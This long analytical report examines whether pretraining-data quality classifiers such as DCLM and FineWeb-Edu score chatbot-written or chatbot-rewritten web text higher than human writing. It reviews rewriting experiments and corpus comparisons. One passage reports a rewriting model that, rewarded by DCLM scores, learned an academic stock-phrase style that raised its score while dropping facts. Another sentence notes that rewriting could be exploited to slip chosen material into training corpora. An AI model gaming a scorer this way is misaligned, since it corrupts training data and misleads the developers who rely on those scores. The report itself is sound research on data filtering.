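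If the classifier gives low scores to the vocabulary of news, it will probably also give a low score to a news article that a chatbot wrote. A product announcement by GPT-4 might likewise resemble the negatives more than it resembles OpenHermes, even though GPT-4 also wrote OpenHermes. So even with this positive set, the authorship claim could hold for explanatory articles but not for other kinds of page.

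### Which half of the positive set does the work?

*Quality Classifier Comparison*, another set of results from the Marin project, suggests that the OpenHermes half did not account for most of the benchmark gain. If it had, developers would have a strong reason to keep machine-written text in their positive sets. The team filtered 42 billion tokens of FineWeb from 2024 with several classifiers, kept the top 20% each time, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. All the classifiers used 200,000 of DCLM's RefinedWeb pages as negatives.

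The team concluded that adding ELI5 examples improved performance more than adding OpenHermes examples, but their written conclusions don't include the size of the difference, so it could be small. The team also tried academic papers, Wikipedia, MMLU questions and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Stack Exchange gave the best results when they measured how well the trained model predicted a set of evaluation texts, with Wikipedia close behind.

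Wikipedia had done badly in DCLM's comparison, but that comparison used a stricter threshold and measured accuracy on tasks. The ranking of positive sets evidently depends on the test. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found that no positive set was best on every benchmark, although the OpenHermes and ELI5 mix was a good baseline across tasks.

The Marin results suggest that human explanations account for much of the benefit, and that a positive set may not need chatbot text to work well. They don't show which half influences individual pages' scores more. GPT-4's typical wording could still raise a page's score while contributing little to the trained model's quality.

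### Later classifiers moved further towards machine text

Developers still use the DCLM classifier as a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a new classifier is 1.35 times as compute-efficient, reaching the same performance with about a quarter less computation. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reused OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples in one of its two classifier set-ups. Other developers have used the same method with different examples.

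| Classifier | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 100,000 OpenHermes examples; 100,000 ELI5 questions with answers | 200,000 web pages |
| GneissWeb (its own classifier) | 190,000 synthetic documents; 10,000 web pages that a model rated highly | 200,000 web pages that a model rated poorly |
| Olmo 3 | OpenHermes, ELI5, UltraChat and WildChat | 30 GB of web pages from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb |

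*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe et al., 2025) describes an IBM dataset that uses two fastText classifiers. One is DCLM's. The other takes 95% of its positives from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and WikiHow-style articles that the model Mixtral-8x7B wrote. The remaining 5% and all the negatives come from 600,000 FineWeb pages that a larger Mixtral model rated for educational value, using a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. These positives scored at least 4 out of 5, and the negatives scored 2 or less.

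This second classifier is close to a detector of Mixtral's prose. Mixtral wrote almost all of the positive examples, while people presumably wrote most of the negatives, so one model's wording habits would predict the label very well. Cosmopedia covers many more genres than OpenHermes, so a classifier trained on it is less likely to favour the question-and-answer form and more likely to favour machine-written text of all kinds.

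GneissWeb's loose filtering limits how much more often chatbot text can pass than human pages. The selection ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the pass rate of human pages, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. GneissWeb keeps about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. If about two-thirds of human pages survive, the ratio is at most 1.5, however strongly the classifier favours chatbot text. DCLM's threshold keeps a tenth of pages, which would allow a ratio of up to about 10.

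Olmo 3's classifier learned from chat transcripts as examples of good text. Ettinger and colleagues followed DCLM in using OpenHermes and ELI5, and added UltraChat-200k, in which ChatGPT generated both sides of each conversation, and WildChat-1M, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT. WildChat alone contains about a million conversations, five times as many documents as DCLM's entire positive set, so transcripts probably outnumber ELI5 answers unless the developers took only a small sample.

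The developers deliberately kept structured question-and-answer pairs and chat data out of the first and longest stage of training, partly because such data has an outsized effect on benchmark results and can make other sources harder to compare. But the classifier that ranks web pages for this stage gives its highest scores to pages whose wording resembles chat data. The developers also used UltraChat and WildChat to test how well their trial models predicted text. Models trained on more chatbot-like pages would tend to do well on that test, which makes a bias in the classifier harder to notice.

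### Does the filter find chatbot text or reject bad pages?

*The Data-Quality Illusion*, first circulated by Nait Saada and colleagues in 2025, gives a strong reason to doubt that a classifier trained on chatbot answers fills a corpus with pages like them. The researchers built filters from several positive sets, applied them to RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered data. They then measured how well each model predicted text from the positive set used to build its filter.

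As the filter tightened, benchmark results generally improved, but the models got better at predicting the positive set only up to a point, then got worse. If filtering worked by resemblance, their predictions should have improved steadily. The same rise and fall occurred with every positive set tested, including the OpenHermes and ELI5 mix, except one made of questions from a benchmark. With OpenOrca, a collection of answers by OpenAI's GPT models, the strictest filters produced models that predicted OpenOrca's text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

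An ideal two-class classifier ranks a page by the ratio of how common that kind of page is in the positive set to how common it is on the ordinary web. If one kind of page makes up 10% of both, its ratio is 1. If another kind makes up 1% of the positive set and 0.05% of the web, its ratio is 20, so the filter ranks it far higher even though the positive set contains ten times as much of the first kind.

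A strict filter therefore rejects pages that resemble the more web-like part of its own positive set. To confirm this, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the documents in one positive set, KnowledgePile, and divided them into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, models trained on the filtered data got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and sharply worse at predicting the lowest. Discarding pages like the low-scoring documents did little harm to benchmark performance, because the high-scoring groups were closer to the benchmark questions.

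In another experiment, the researchers used an OpenOrca filter to select the top 20% of the web corpus, a "high-quality" set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1% on a benchmark. They then used the set as the positives for a second filter and trained a model on that filter's top 1% of pages. This model scored 53.8%, higher than the first model, so imitating the first set as closely as possible was not the best strategy. They conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad pages at scale.

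They also found a preference unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to score short pages higher. Removing short documents from the positive set didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when the team also matched the lengths of the negatives. fastText averages over the page, so length is less directly available to it, but the example shows how easily a classifier can learn to score an accidental difference between two datasets as quality.

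These experiments used sBert, a neural network that embeds whole sentences, with a simple classifier on top, so the results may not carry over exactly to fastText. The type of model can matter a good deal. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different people's websites, compared a linear classifier with a filter that measured perplexity. Both used Wikipedia as their reference, but the correlation between their preferences was only 0.38.

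A more important limit for the question of AI-written text is that RedPajama-V2 came out in 2023 and contains few pages written by chatbots, so even a filter that strongly favoured them would have found few to keep. The likelihood ratio suggests that chatbot prose would get the highest scores on a newer crawl, because it is common in OpenHermes and was extremely rare on the web that supplied DCLM's negatives. A filter that mainly rejects noise on an old crawl can therefore still favour chatbot text on a new one.

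Taking the negatives from a recent crawl would weaken this preference. The invented phrase in the earlier example appeared in 2.2% of positives and 0.2% of web pages, a ratio of 11. If the AI-written pages in a 2026 crawl (about 24%, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate) used the phrase as often as OpenHermes does, it would appear in about 1.1% of all pages in that crawl. With negatives from that crawl, the ratio would be only 2. Olmo 3's developers instead added chat transcripts to the positives, took their negatives from DCLM's pre-2023 pages, and applied the classifier to crawls that run to the end of 2024.

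## Does a page score higher after a chatbot rewrites it?

Pages score higher on average after a chatbot rewrites them. Rewriting experiments come closest to a controlled test of whether style raises quality classifiers' scores, because the topic and source stay the same. But rewriting can also remove menus, shorten a page or alter its facts, and in these experiments a language model always replaces the original writer.

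### Web pages as encyclopaedia entries

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open chat model, rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA's work on its Nemotron-CC corpus. The last column of the table shows how many pages scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed a threshold of 3 afterwards.

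| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages lifted over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The average rise in score is also a poor guide to how many pages pass the filter. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose the least, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it was the worst of the three, letting through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

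The paper gives two figures for the share of pages that go from rejected to accepted under FineWeb-Edu. The abstract gives about 7% of the documents evaluated, while the body gives 6% and lists 7% for the Mixtral classifier instead. The earlier preprint by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz contains the same mismatch. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 6% is a share of all rewritten pages or only of those whose originals scored 2 or less. The difference is small, because about nine in ten FineWeb pages score 2 or less, so 6% of them is about 5.5% of all pages. This ambiguity can't explain the mismatch, since converting to a share of all pages would lower the 6% rather than raise it.

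About 8% of FineWeb passes the FineWeb-Edu threshold. If rewriting lifts another 6% of pages above it and no page drops out, 14% pass, so rewritten pages pass roughly 1.7 times as often as their originals. The true ratio is probably lower, because some pages just above the threshold must drop below it when rewritten, and the paper doesn't count those.

The effect is uneven across three examples in the paper. A tea drinker's review, which begins "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had", scored 0.52. The rewrite, which has a formal heading and includes the phrase "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76. That rounds to 3, so FineWeb-Edu would keep it as educational material. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A teaching resource about binary code, already well organised, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

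The tea review has almost nothing to do with a school curriculum in either version, so the FineWeb-Edu prompt's reward for coherent writing can't justify admitting it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could exploit this weakness to get chosen material into training corpora.

They also checked whether the effect depended on subject by sorting FineWeb pages into 26 domains, sampling 20,000 from each, and comparing FineWeb-Edu scores before and after rewriting. The average score rose in every domain. In "Books and Literature", about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median of the originals, compared with the half expected if rewriting made no difference. Scores still depended heavily on subject, with science among the highest-scoring domains.

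### DCLM scores before and after rewriting

Some developers rewrite rejected pages so that they can train on them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, ReWire, in *Recycling the Web*. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite pages from the pool that DCLM filters, scored the results with a DCLM-style classifier and kept the top tenth. Of the rewrites they kept, 81.7% came from pages outside the top tenth of the originals.

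The 81.7% figure mainly shows that rewriting changed the ranking of the pages a lot. It doesn't show that rewriting greatly raised their scores, because the team would have kept a tenth of the rewrites whatever they scored. If rewriting had raised every page's score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same, and none of the selected rewrites would have come from rejected pages. If rewriting had shuffled the ranking at random, 90% would have. Nguyen and colleagues also found a rank correlation of only 0.179 between the scores of 10,000 pages and the scores of their rewrites.

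They also trained a separate classifier for the rewrites, using DCLM's positive examples but other rewrites as the negatives. Llama wrote all of those negatives, so wording common to its output would have been less useful for telling the classes apart. Scores from this classifier aren't comparable with scores from DCLM's.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) avoided this problem by scoring both versions with DCLM's own classifier. They used reinforcement learning to train small rewriting models, rewarding them for high scores from DataMan, a language model that rates documents on a list of quality criteria. They also rewarded the models for preserving a page's meaning, structure and length. The cut-off for the top tenth was a DCLM score of 0.018 among original pages, more than 0.2 among RePro rewrites, and about 0.03 among rewrites from the best rival method.

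Probabilities this small are easier to compare as values of z, the average from which fastText computes them. The top-tenth cut-off rose from about −4.0 to −1.4 with RePro and to about −3.5 with the best rival. A single stock phrase might add only 0.004 to the z of a 500-word page, so RePro must have changed the wording throughout to produce a rise of 2.6.

Yu and Xiong also report that 63.5% of RePro's top tenth came from pages outside the original top tenth. Every rewrite in that group scored far above the original cut-off of 0.018, so rewriting lifted at least 6% of the whole pool, or about 7% of the rejected pages, over DCLM's threshold. This estimate treats shares of text and shares of pages as the same, which is only roughly true. The real number must be higher, because rewrites of other rejected pages will have scored between 0.018 and 0.2, enough to pass the threshold but too low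 for RePro's top tenth.

RePro is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to tidy up an article, because its training rewarded rewrites that scored well on one measure of quality, and the improvement evidently carried over to another. The rival methods, mostly ordinary models following a prompt, are a better guide, and they raised the cut-off score for the top tenth much less.

DataMan scores can rise without such training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that an untuned model's rewrites raised the average from 3.28 to 4.10 out of 5, while rewrites by a model tuned for the purpose averaged 4.26. But the gain depends on the rewriter and its instructions. When Yu and Xiong prompted an untuned model to clean and paraphrase pages while changing as little as possible, the share with the top DataMan score rose only from 20%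 to 25%.

### Cleaning up the page

Web pages often contain leftover menus, links and notices, and a rewrite usually removes them. This can raise a DCLM score even if no sentence of the main text changes. Suppose a fifth of a page's words and word pairs come from menus and contribute −5 on average, while the rest contribute −2 on average. The page's z is then −2.6. Deleting the menus raises z to −2 and the probability from 0.07 to 0.12.

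One of Yu and Xiong's examples is an abstract of a philosophy article, followed by catalogue commands such as "Save to my reading list". RePro deleted the commands and paraphrased the abstract, and the page moved from the 36th percentile of DCLM scores to the 96th. We can't tell how much of that increase came from the deletion. A stew recipe is more informative because it had hardly any clutter to delete. RePro reworded the recipe and split its single paragraph into numbered steps, and the page moved from the 83rd percentile to the 95th.

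The right control is to delete the clutter, leave the remaining sentences alone and score the page again. Yu and Xiong's comparison includes a rival method close to this, ProX, which uses small programs to delete or normalise text without rewriting the prose. Of the top tenth of ProX's output, 39.0% came from pages outside the original top tenth, compared with 42.5% for WRAP, which rewrites pages in the style of Wikipedia. Cleaning alone appears to change the ranking about as much as a Wikipedia-style rewrite, though the percentages don't show how much either one raises the scores.

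This is less of a worry for the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, because FineWeb's developers had already extracted the main text and filtered the pages, and the prompt included an instruction to keep even inessential facts. Qwen kept the image credits in the lesson on binary code, for example. The tea review had no menus to remove, but its score still rose by more than two points.

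### Length and the scoring window

The educational classifiers score only the first 512 tokens of a page. If a model condenses a 900-token page to 500 tokens, the classifier can score the whole page, including a useful explanation that previously fell after the cutoff. A rewrite of the same length can also move the main point from the end to the beginning.

Rewriting often shortens pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model whose developers rewrote 84 billion tokens of web text into 73 billion. They suspect that rewriting dropped repetitive, colloquial and non-educational passages. This would make the remaining text more educational on average, even if its style hadn't changed.

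Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's 10% limit on changes in length reduces the problem, but they don't report how closely Qwen's rewrites kept to the limit. The rewritten haiku post is about 16% longer by word count. A proper control would score passages of equal length that contain the same facts in the same order. None of these studies reports such a comparison. It would take little work, since the rewritten pages already exist, and could start with pages that fit inside the window in both versions.

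The DCLM classifier has no such window, but length could still affect its score by changing the proportion of the page that is clear explanation.

### Added and missing facts

A rewrite may score higher because it contains better information. This is a serious problem when comparing pages with their ReWire rewrites, because ReWire's prompt presents the web page as an AI assistant's draft and asks for an improved response. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can fill gaps and add knowledge. In one of their examples, the original is machine-generated gibberish containing phrases such as "insert excel into onenote", and the rewrite is a usable guide with three methods and numbered steps. Any sensible quality classifier should prefer the rewrite, so the comparison can't show whether classifiers are biased towards assistant style.

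Despite instructions to add nothing, Qwen ended its rewrite of the binary code lesson with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. That page's score didn't rise, so the added sentence didn't produce a false gain. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and that their figures are approximate.

Researchers could remove this confound by checking each rewrite fact by fact and comparing scores only for pairs whose facts match. Yu and Xiong used a similar check to compare rewriting methods. They extracted the key points from 30,000 originals and tested whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro preserved 95% of the points and omitted far fewer than ReWire or WRAP. The same check could be used to select the faithful pairs.

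One of their side experiments suggests that a rewrite can score well without adding facts. They trained a version of the rewriter with the DCLM score as the quality reward. The reward rose quickly and levelled off at a high value, and the model developed an academic tone. They print its rewrite of a short page of facts about Gallipoli, the First World War campaign in Turkey. The original lists the number of dead from each of five countries or empires. The rewrite omits all of these numbers. It includes the phrase "the text outlines five significant facts", then uses "additionally", "furthermore" and "finally" before ending with a summary.

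This is good evidence that the DCLM classifier rewards a style of writing, because nobody told the model to write this way. It arrived at the style by searching for whatever raised the score. However, this is a single printed example, and this kind of optimisation finds extreme weaknesses that ordinary text may rarely trigger. The example shows which style the classifier prefers, but not how much that preference raises the score of a typical chatbot article.

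### Encyclopaedia style and chatbot style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked for Wikipedia entries, which differ somewhat from chatbot answers. An encyclopaedia entry is impersonal, whereas a chatbot is more likely to address the reader as "you", give steps and offer advice. FineWeb-Edu's classifier might score the encyclopaedic style much higher than the chatbot style. Its prompt mentions textbooks and tutorials, which resemble both styles.

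The two styles overlap in practice, because a chatbot asked for Wikipedia prose still writes partly like a chatbot. Qwen's rewrites use headings for very short texts, and one describes a resource as "practical and engaging". RePro's instructions were only to paraphrase clearly, with no mention of an encyclopaedia, and its DCLM scores still rose. The rise therefore doesn't depend on a Wikipedia prompt, at least for that classifier.

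A better test would have the same model rewrite the same pages in several styles, including a chatbot answer, an encyclopaedia entry and a plain version with short, informal sentences and no lists. If all the versions scored equally well, the effect would come from rewriting in general, whereas it would come from the style if the plain version scored no better than the original.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve rewriting prompts, including a Wikipedia paraphrase, a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions and a summary. Its main results concern how well models perform after training on each kind of text. But Hugging Face says in a web post about the same project that its pipeline also scored every rewritten document with both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and recorded the change in score. Breaking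 down those changes by prompt would show which styles each classifier favours.

None of the twelve prompts asks for a deliberately plain rewrite. The closest asks the model to continue a document in the same style. The result has the human original's style but new content written by a model, so it could help separate the effects of style and authorship.

The existing evidence that style affects scores is fairly strong even without these controls. Rewriting raises scores from classifiers trained in quite different ways, across all subjects tested, and in individual cases where removing clutter or adding facts can't explain the rise. It is still uncertain how much of the average rise is due to style, and whether a conversational answer gains as much as an encyclopaedia entry.

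### Would a human rewrite score as well?

Rewriting experiments can't settle the authorship claim because they change the author and the style at the same time. Qwen rewrote the tea drinker's casual text in a formal style, so we don't know how a formal version by the tea drinker or a professional editor would have scored.

None of the rewriting studies discussed here used human rewriters. The obvious control is to give people the same pages and instructions. If their versions scored as high as Qwen's, the classifier would be scoring the style highly, and people who already write that way would benefit equally. If Qwen's versions still scored higher, the classifier would be responding to something more specific to machine prose, such as a model's habitual choice of words. Human rewriting would cost far more per page than running Qwen, but a few hundred pages would probably be enough to detect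 an average difference as large as FineWeb-Edu's 0.3 points.

My guess is that skilled human rewriters would raise FineWeb-Edu scores by most of what a chatbot does, since that classifier learned from pages written almost entirely by people. The result for DCLM is harder to predict because its positive examples include so much text written by GPT-4.

Even a large gap between human and machine rewrites would not show how often AI-written web text passes the classifier. Qwen's rewrites cover the same mix of subjects as the originals, but people who publish chatbot text choose their own subjects and usually ask for a new article rather than a faithful rewrite.

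## Do chatbot answers and chat transcripts outscore what people write?

Comparing human writing with text a model wrote from scratch is closer to the real situation than a rewriting experiment, but the results are harder to interpret because the two sets usually differ in subject as well as authorship.

The results so far are mixed. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gives high scores to model-written answers on encyclopaedic subjects. But a similar classifier scored models' imitations of YouTube comments about the same as comments written by people.

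### Questions and answers from SYNTH

*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the company Pleias and several universities generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For a typical document, one model writes a question about a passage from an article, and another writes out reasoning and an answer. The team varied the imagined user among experts, professionals and informal readers. They also designed a fifth of the questions to produce a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply.

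The team first measured SYNTH's quality with Propella-1, a separate tool for annotating documents. They also scored 100 English documents from each of six corpora with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, to check that Propella-1 wasn't just giving high scores to encyclopaedic style.

| Corpus | Contents | Mean score (0–5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Model-written questions, reasoning and answers | 2.23 | 2.10–2.35 |
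| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA's web corpus, high-quality portion only | 1.72 | 1.56–1.88 |
| FineWiki | Wikipedia articles | 1.64 | 1.49–1.79 |
| Common Corpus | Open texts, including digitised heritage collections and scientific literature | 1.49 | 1.36–1.62 |
| FinePDFs | Text from PDF files | 1.34 | 1.19–1.49 |
| FineWeb | Web pages after heuristic filtering | 1.21 | 1.09–1.33 |

A hundred documents is a small sample, but SYNTH's interval doesn't overlap any of the others. The FineWeb average is also very close to the 1.19 that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found for 100,000 pages. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain SYNTH's lead.

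Even so, the average SYNTH document would not get into FineWeb-Edu, which requires a raw score of about 2.5. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, so if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a third of SYNTH documents would pass, compared with about 8% of FineWeb. The bell curve is a crude assumption. For FineWeb, it predicts a pass rate of only 2% because it misses the long tail of high-scoring pages. But SYNTH's pass rate is very probably well above FineWeb's.

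Much of that difference probably comes from subject matter. Most of SYNTH's source articles come from Wikipedia's list of "vital" articles, which editors chose for their broad importance, and the team added others on law, medicine and chemistry. FineWeb includes shop pages, hotel pages and match reports, which would score low on educational value whoever wrote them.

FineWiki is a better comparison because people wrote it and it covers encyclopaedic subjects, and SYNTH still scores 0.59 points higher. But Wikipedia has many articles on villages, minor athletes and old television episodes, few of which would appear on a list of vital subjects. The team could have mostly avoided this problem by scoring the original Wikipedia passages alongside the documents generated from them.

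The team points out that FineWiki, the most encyclopaedic of the six corpora, did not rank first. This is good evidence that encyclopaedic style alone doesn't earn a very high score. It is consistent with the finding that a Wikipedia-style rewrite adds about 0.3 points to a web page's score, because an article about a village railway station would still be well below the threshold with an extra 0.3 points.

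It is also unclear which part of a SYNTH document accounts for its score. The classifier reads 512 tokens at a time, so the team averaged its scores over up to four consecutive windows. FineWeb-Edu's own pipeline would score only the first window, which in a SYNTH document contains the question and at least the beginning of the reasoning, but may contain none of the answer. The reasoning is in a compressed notation, with arrows for logical steps and symbols for degrees of certainty, so it looks unlike a polished chatbot reply. According to the team, SYNTH's advantage in educational value on Propella-1 does not depend on the reasoning, but with the FineWeb-Edu classifier they scored only complete documents.

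### Model-written encyclopaedia articles

A second comparison uses finished articles with no visible reasoning. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu classifier to other languages. They had a Qwen model translate about 5 million web pages into English, scored the translations with the original classifier, and then trained a small network to predict those scores from the untranslated pages.

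To test the result, Sabolčec and colleagues had another Qwen model write encyclopaedia articles in eight languages, including English, Kazakh and Basque, and compared the articles' scores with those of ordinary web pages. The new classifier distinguished the two kinds of text even in languages missing from its training data, although its scores in those languages were lower overall. They plot the scores without stating averages, so there is no figure to compare with SYNTH's 2.23.

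In this test, the model's articles were the examples of higher-quality text and the web pages were the examples of lower-quality text, so a classifier that scored the two alike would have failed. This is a sensible way to check a classifier in Kazakh, where good reference texts are scarce. But it assumes that the model's articles deserve higher scores, so it can't show whether the classifier overrates them.

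The subjects again favour the model. Its article titles fall into 19 categories, such as animals, countries, scientists and historical events, whereas the web pages can be about anything. However, the categories also include games, films and music, with titles such as "Minecraft", "Grand Theft Auto" and "Shaggy". These articles are written in the same style as the one on octopuses, but their subjects are much further from a school curriculum. If they were scored separately and did nearly as well as the rest, style would explain most of the model's advantage.

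The classifier also cannot check whether an article is true. The prompt asks for an encyclopaedia-style article about each title in the context of its category. The titles all came from a small model's suggestions and the researchers' examples, and one of them is "Greta Garbo" in the category of philosophers. A fluent but false article about Garbo as a philosopher might well score higher than an accurate but untidy page about Kant.

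In another example, the researchers gave Qwen a Danish page about deutzia, a garden shrub, with a version of the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The page reads like a machine translation from English, and even contains a garbled code for an English apostrophe followed by a stray "s". Qwen called the text coherent and well structured and gave it a 3, high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu. This is only one page, and FineWeb-Edu used a different rater, but the example suggests that machine-produced text can pass without being especially polished if it explains something in an orderly way.

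### Tutorials, FAQs, tables and word problems

SYNTH and the encyclopaedia articles might give the impression that any instructive text from a model scores well. The FinePhrase project at Hugging Face offers some evidence that the format matters. Niklaus and colleagues had small models turn web pages into four kinds of teaching material:

- a step-by-step tutorial, with numbered steps or bullet points where suitable
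- a list of frequently asked questions, ordered from basic to advanced
- a table of the key information, followed by one question and its answer
- a mathematical word problem with a worked solution.

The tutorial and the FAQ resemble what a chatbot writes when asked to explain a subject. A table is much less like continuous prose.

Hugging Face scored these rewrites with both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a blog post about the results, reports that some of the formats that produced the best models scored lower than the original pages. It suggests that a classifier may give a table or a word problem a lower score because the text no longer looks like the educational prose the classifier was trained to score highly. This account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than the scores for each format would be.

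If the account is right, it counts against the idea that classifiers favour everything a model writes. A low score for word problems would also be a little surprising, since the FineWeb-Edu prompt rewards exercises with solutions. It would suggest that the small classifier learned to recognise explanatory prose better than it learned the prompt's criteria. It could also mean that the word problems were poor. Only 68% of the 1,000 that Niklaus and colleagues inspected from one of their generators, SmolLM2, had complete solutions.

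Another reason for caution is that Niklaus and colleagues' standard set-up started with pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had already scored 4 or 5. Those scores had little room to rise and much more to fall. The pages also got into the sample partly because some feature of their wording happened to suit the classifier, and a rewrite may lose that feature.

Rewriting can lower the score of a high-scoring web page even if it raises the score of a typical one. Suppose it raises the average score from 1.2 to 1.5, and that the scores before and after have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. A page that started at 4 was 2.8 points above the old average, so we should expect its rewrite to be 0.7 × 2.8, or about 2 points, above the new average. That gives it a score of about 3.5, half a point lower than before. The correlation of 0.7 is invented, but the real one could easily be lower,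 as it was between pages and their rewrites in the ReWire study.

A drop from the original score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier penalises a format. Differences between formats are better evidence, because every format starts from the same pages. If tables fell by a full point and tutorials by a tenth of a point, the selection of source pages could not explain the difference. The project also rewrote pages that had scored 0 or 1, where selection would tend to raise scores instead. If a format scored lower than the others with both kinds of source page, that would show that the classifier penalises it.

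### Comments by models and by people

In all these comparisons, the model was writing an explanation. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* instead looks at models imitating people on the internet. Tripto and colleagues collected comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos about news, pop culture and technology, all from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written any of them. They then had 35 language models write comments on the same videos, matched in length to the human ones.

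In the simplest version, one model wrote all the comments on a video. In others, several models wrote them, or the researchers gave each model themes to comment on, taken from the human comments. Because a single comment is too short to resemble a training document, the researchers combined comments into longer documents before applying a series of filters modelled on GneissWeb and NVIDIA's data-curation software.

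Documents made from human comments, and those from the version that combined several models with assigned themes, were among the most likely to survive the pretraining pipeline. Documents from a single model survived less often. On the face of it, the pipeline favored human text over chatbot text.

But no quality classifier was responsible for that result. Tripto and colleagues ran two classifiers, both from NVIDIA, and used their scores only to describe the documents. The filters that removed documents were different:

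| Step | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | Those sharing many 40-token passages with an earlier document |
| Readability | The least readable 1% |
| Tokenisation | Those with a very unusual number of tokens per character |
| Perplexity | Those that GPT-2, a small language model, found unusually easy or hard to predict |
| Semantic deduplication | Those with almost the same meaning as an earlier document, judged by their embeddings |

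The first step removed nothing. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to diversity, which suggests that the last step caused them, since it is the only other step that checks for repetition. A model that writes hundreds of comments on a phone review will praise the camera many times in slightly different words. Human commenters also repeat one another, but they go off topic more often.

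This explanation is plausible, but some of the advantage of the comments with assigned themes may also come from how the researchers packed comments into documents. They combined human comments in date order and aimed for about 200 words per document. For comments with assigned themes, they kept each theme separate and aimed for only 40 words. Short documents on separate themes are less likely to resemble one another than long documents that each mix several themes.

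The result may not apply to the main corpora in any case. Olmo 3 uses exact and near-copy matching, which is designed to find repeated wording and would probably miss two comments that make the same point in different words. Semantic deduplication might remove a good deal of repetitive chatbot text, but that would not show how the quality classifier scores such text.

One of the two classifiers predicts educational value and appears to be one that favoured the Wikipedia-style rewrites in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment. Here it gave similar, mostly low scores to human and model-written documents. Yet two annotators who did not know where the comments came from rated the human ones as more natural, giving sets of human comments an average of 4.28 out of 5 and sets from a single model 2.74.

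The classifier apparently scores model-written text higher when it reads like an encyclopaedia, but not when it reads like YouTube comments. This fits the claim that classifiers favour a style much better than the claim that they favour machine authorship. The evidence against the authorship claim is limited, though, because comments contain so little educational material. If nearly every document scores close to the bottom of the scale, a modest increase for machine authorship would be hard to detect and would lift few documents over a threshold.

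The second classifier sorts documents into low, medium and high quality. Comments that models wrote without assigned themes were concentrated in the medium tier, while human comments were more spread out. Whether this pattern favors model text depends on the quality threshold for keeping a document.

| Quality tier | Human documents | Model-written documents |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 5% |
| Medium | 55% | 85% |
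| Low | 25% | 10% |

A filter that discards only the low tier keeps 90% of the model-written documents and 75% of the human-written ones, a selection ratio of 1.2. A filter that keeps only the high tier has a ratio of 0.25. The same classifier would therefore raise the share of chatbot text under loose filtering and cut it sharply under strict filtering.

This could matter outside YouTube. Chatbots rarely produce the garbled or abusive text found on the worst web pages, but they may also produce fewer texts that a classifier scores very highly. Loose filters like GneissWeb's would then favour chatbot text more reliably than a filter that keeps only the top 10%. The pattern may well be different for explanatory text, since DCLM's positive examples include so many chatbot answers.

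### How would the filters treat a chat transcript?

None of the studies discussed here scored real chat transcripts with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier. SYNTH comes closest, because each document begins with a user's question. Its high average FineWeb-Edu score suggests that opening with a question doesn't prevent a document from scoring well. But each SYNTH document contains a single exchange on an encyclopaedic subject, with no greetings, misunderstandings or changes of topic.

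Someone might share a chatbot conversation about a loaf that didn't rise. The web page might begin with the chatbot's logo, a sign-up button and a warning about mistakes. The user writes, "ok so its flat AGAIN, what am i doing wrong". The chatbot asks about the flour and the yeast, and the user answers in six words. The chatbot then explains how yeast works and lists four things to try. The user thanks it and asks for help with an email to a landlord.

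The explanation of yeast might score well on either classifier if published alone, but the rest of the transcript could change the score. The table lists the likely effects, inferred from how the two classifiers work.

| Part of the transcript | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Logo, buttons and notices | Lower the score and use up part of the 512-token window | Lower the score in proportion to their length |
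| Labels showing who is speaking | Probably matter little | Matter little unless the turns are very short |
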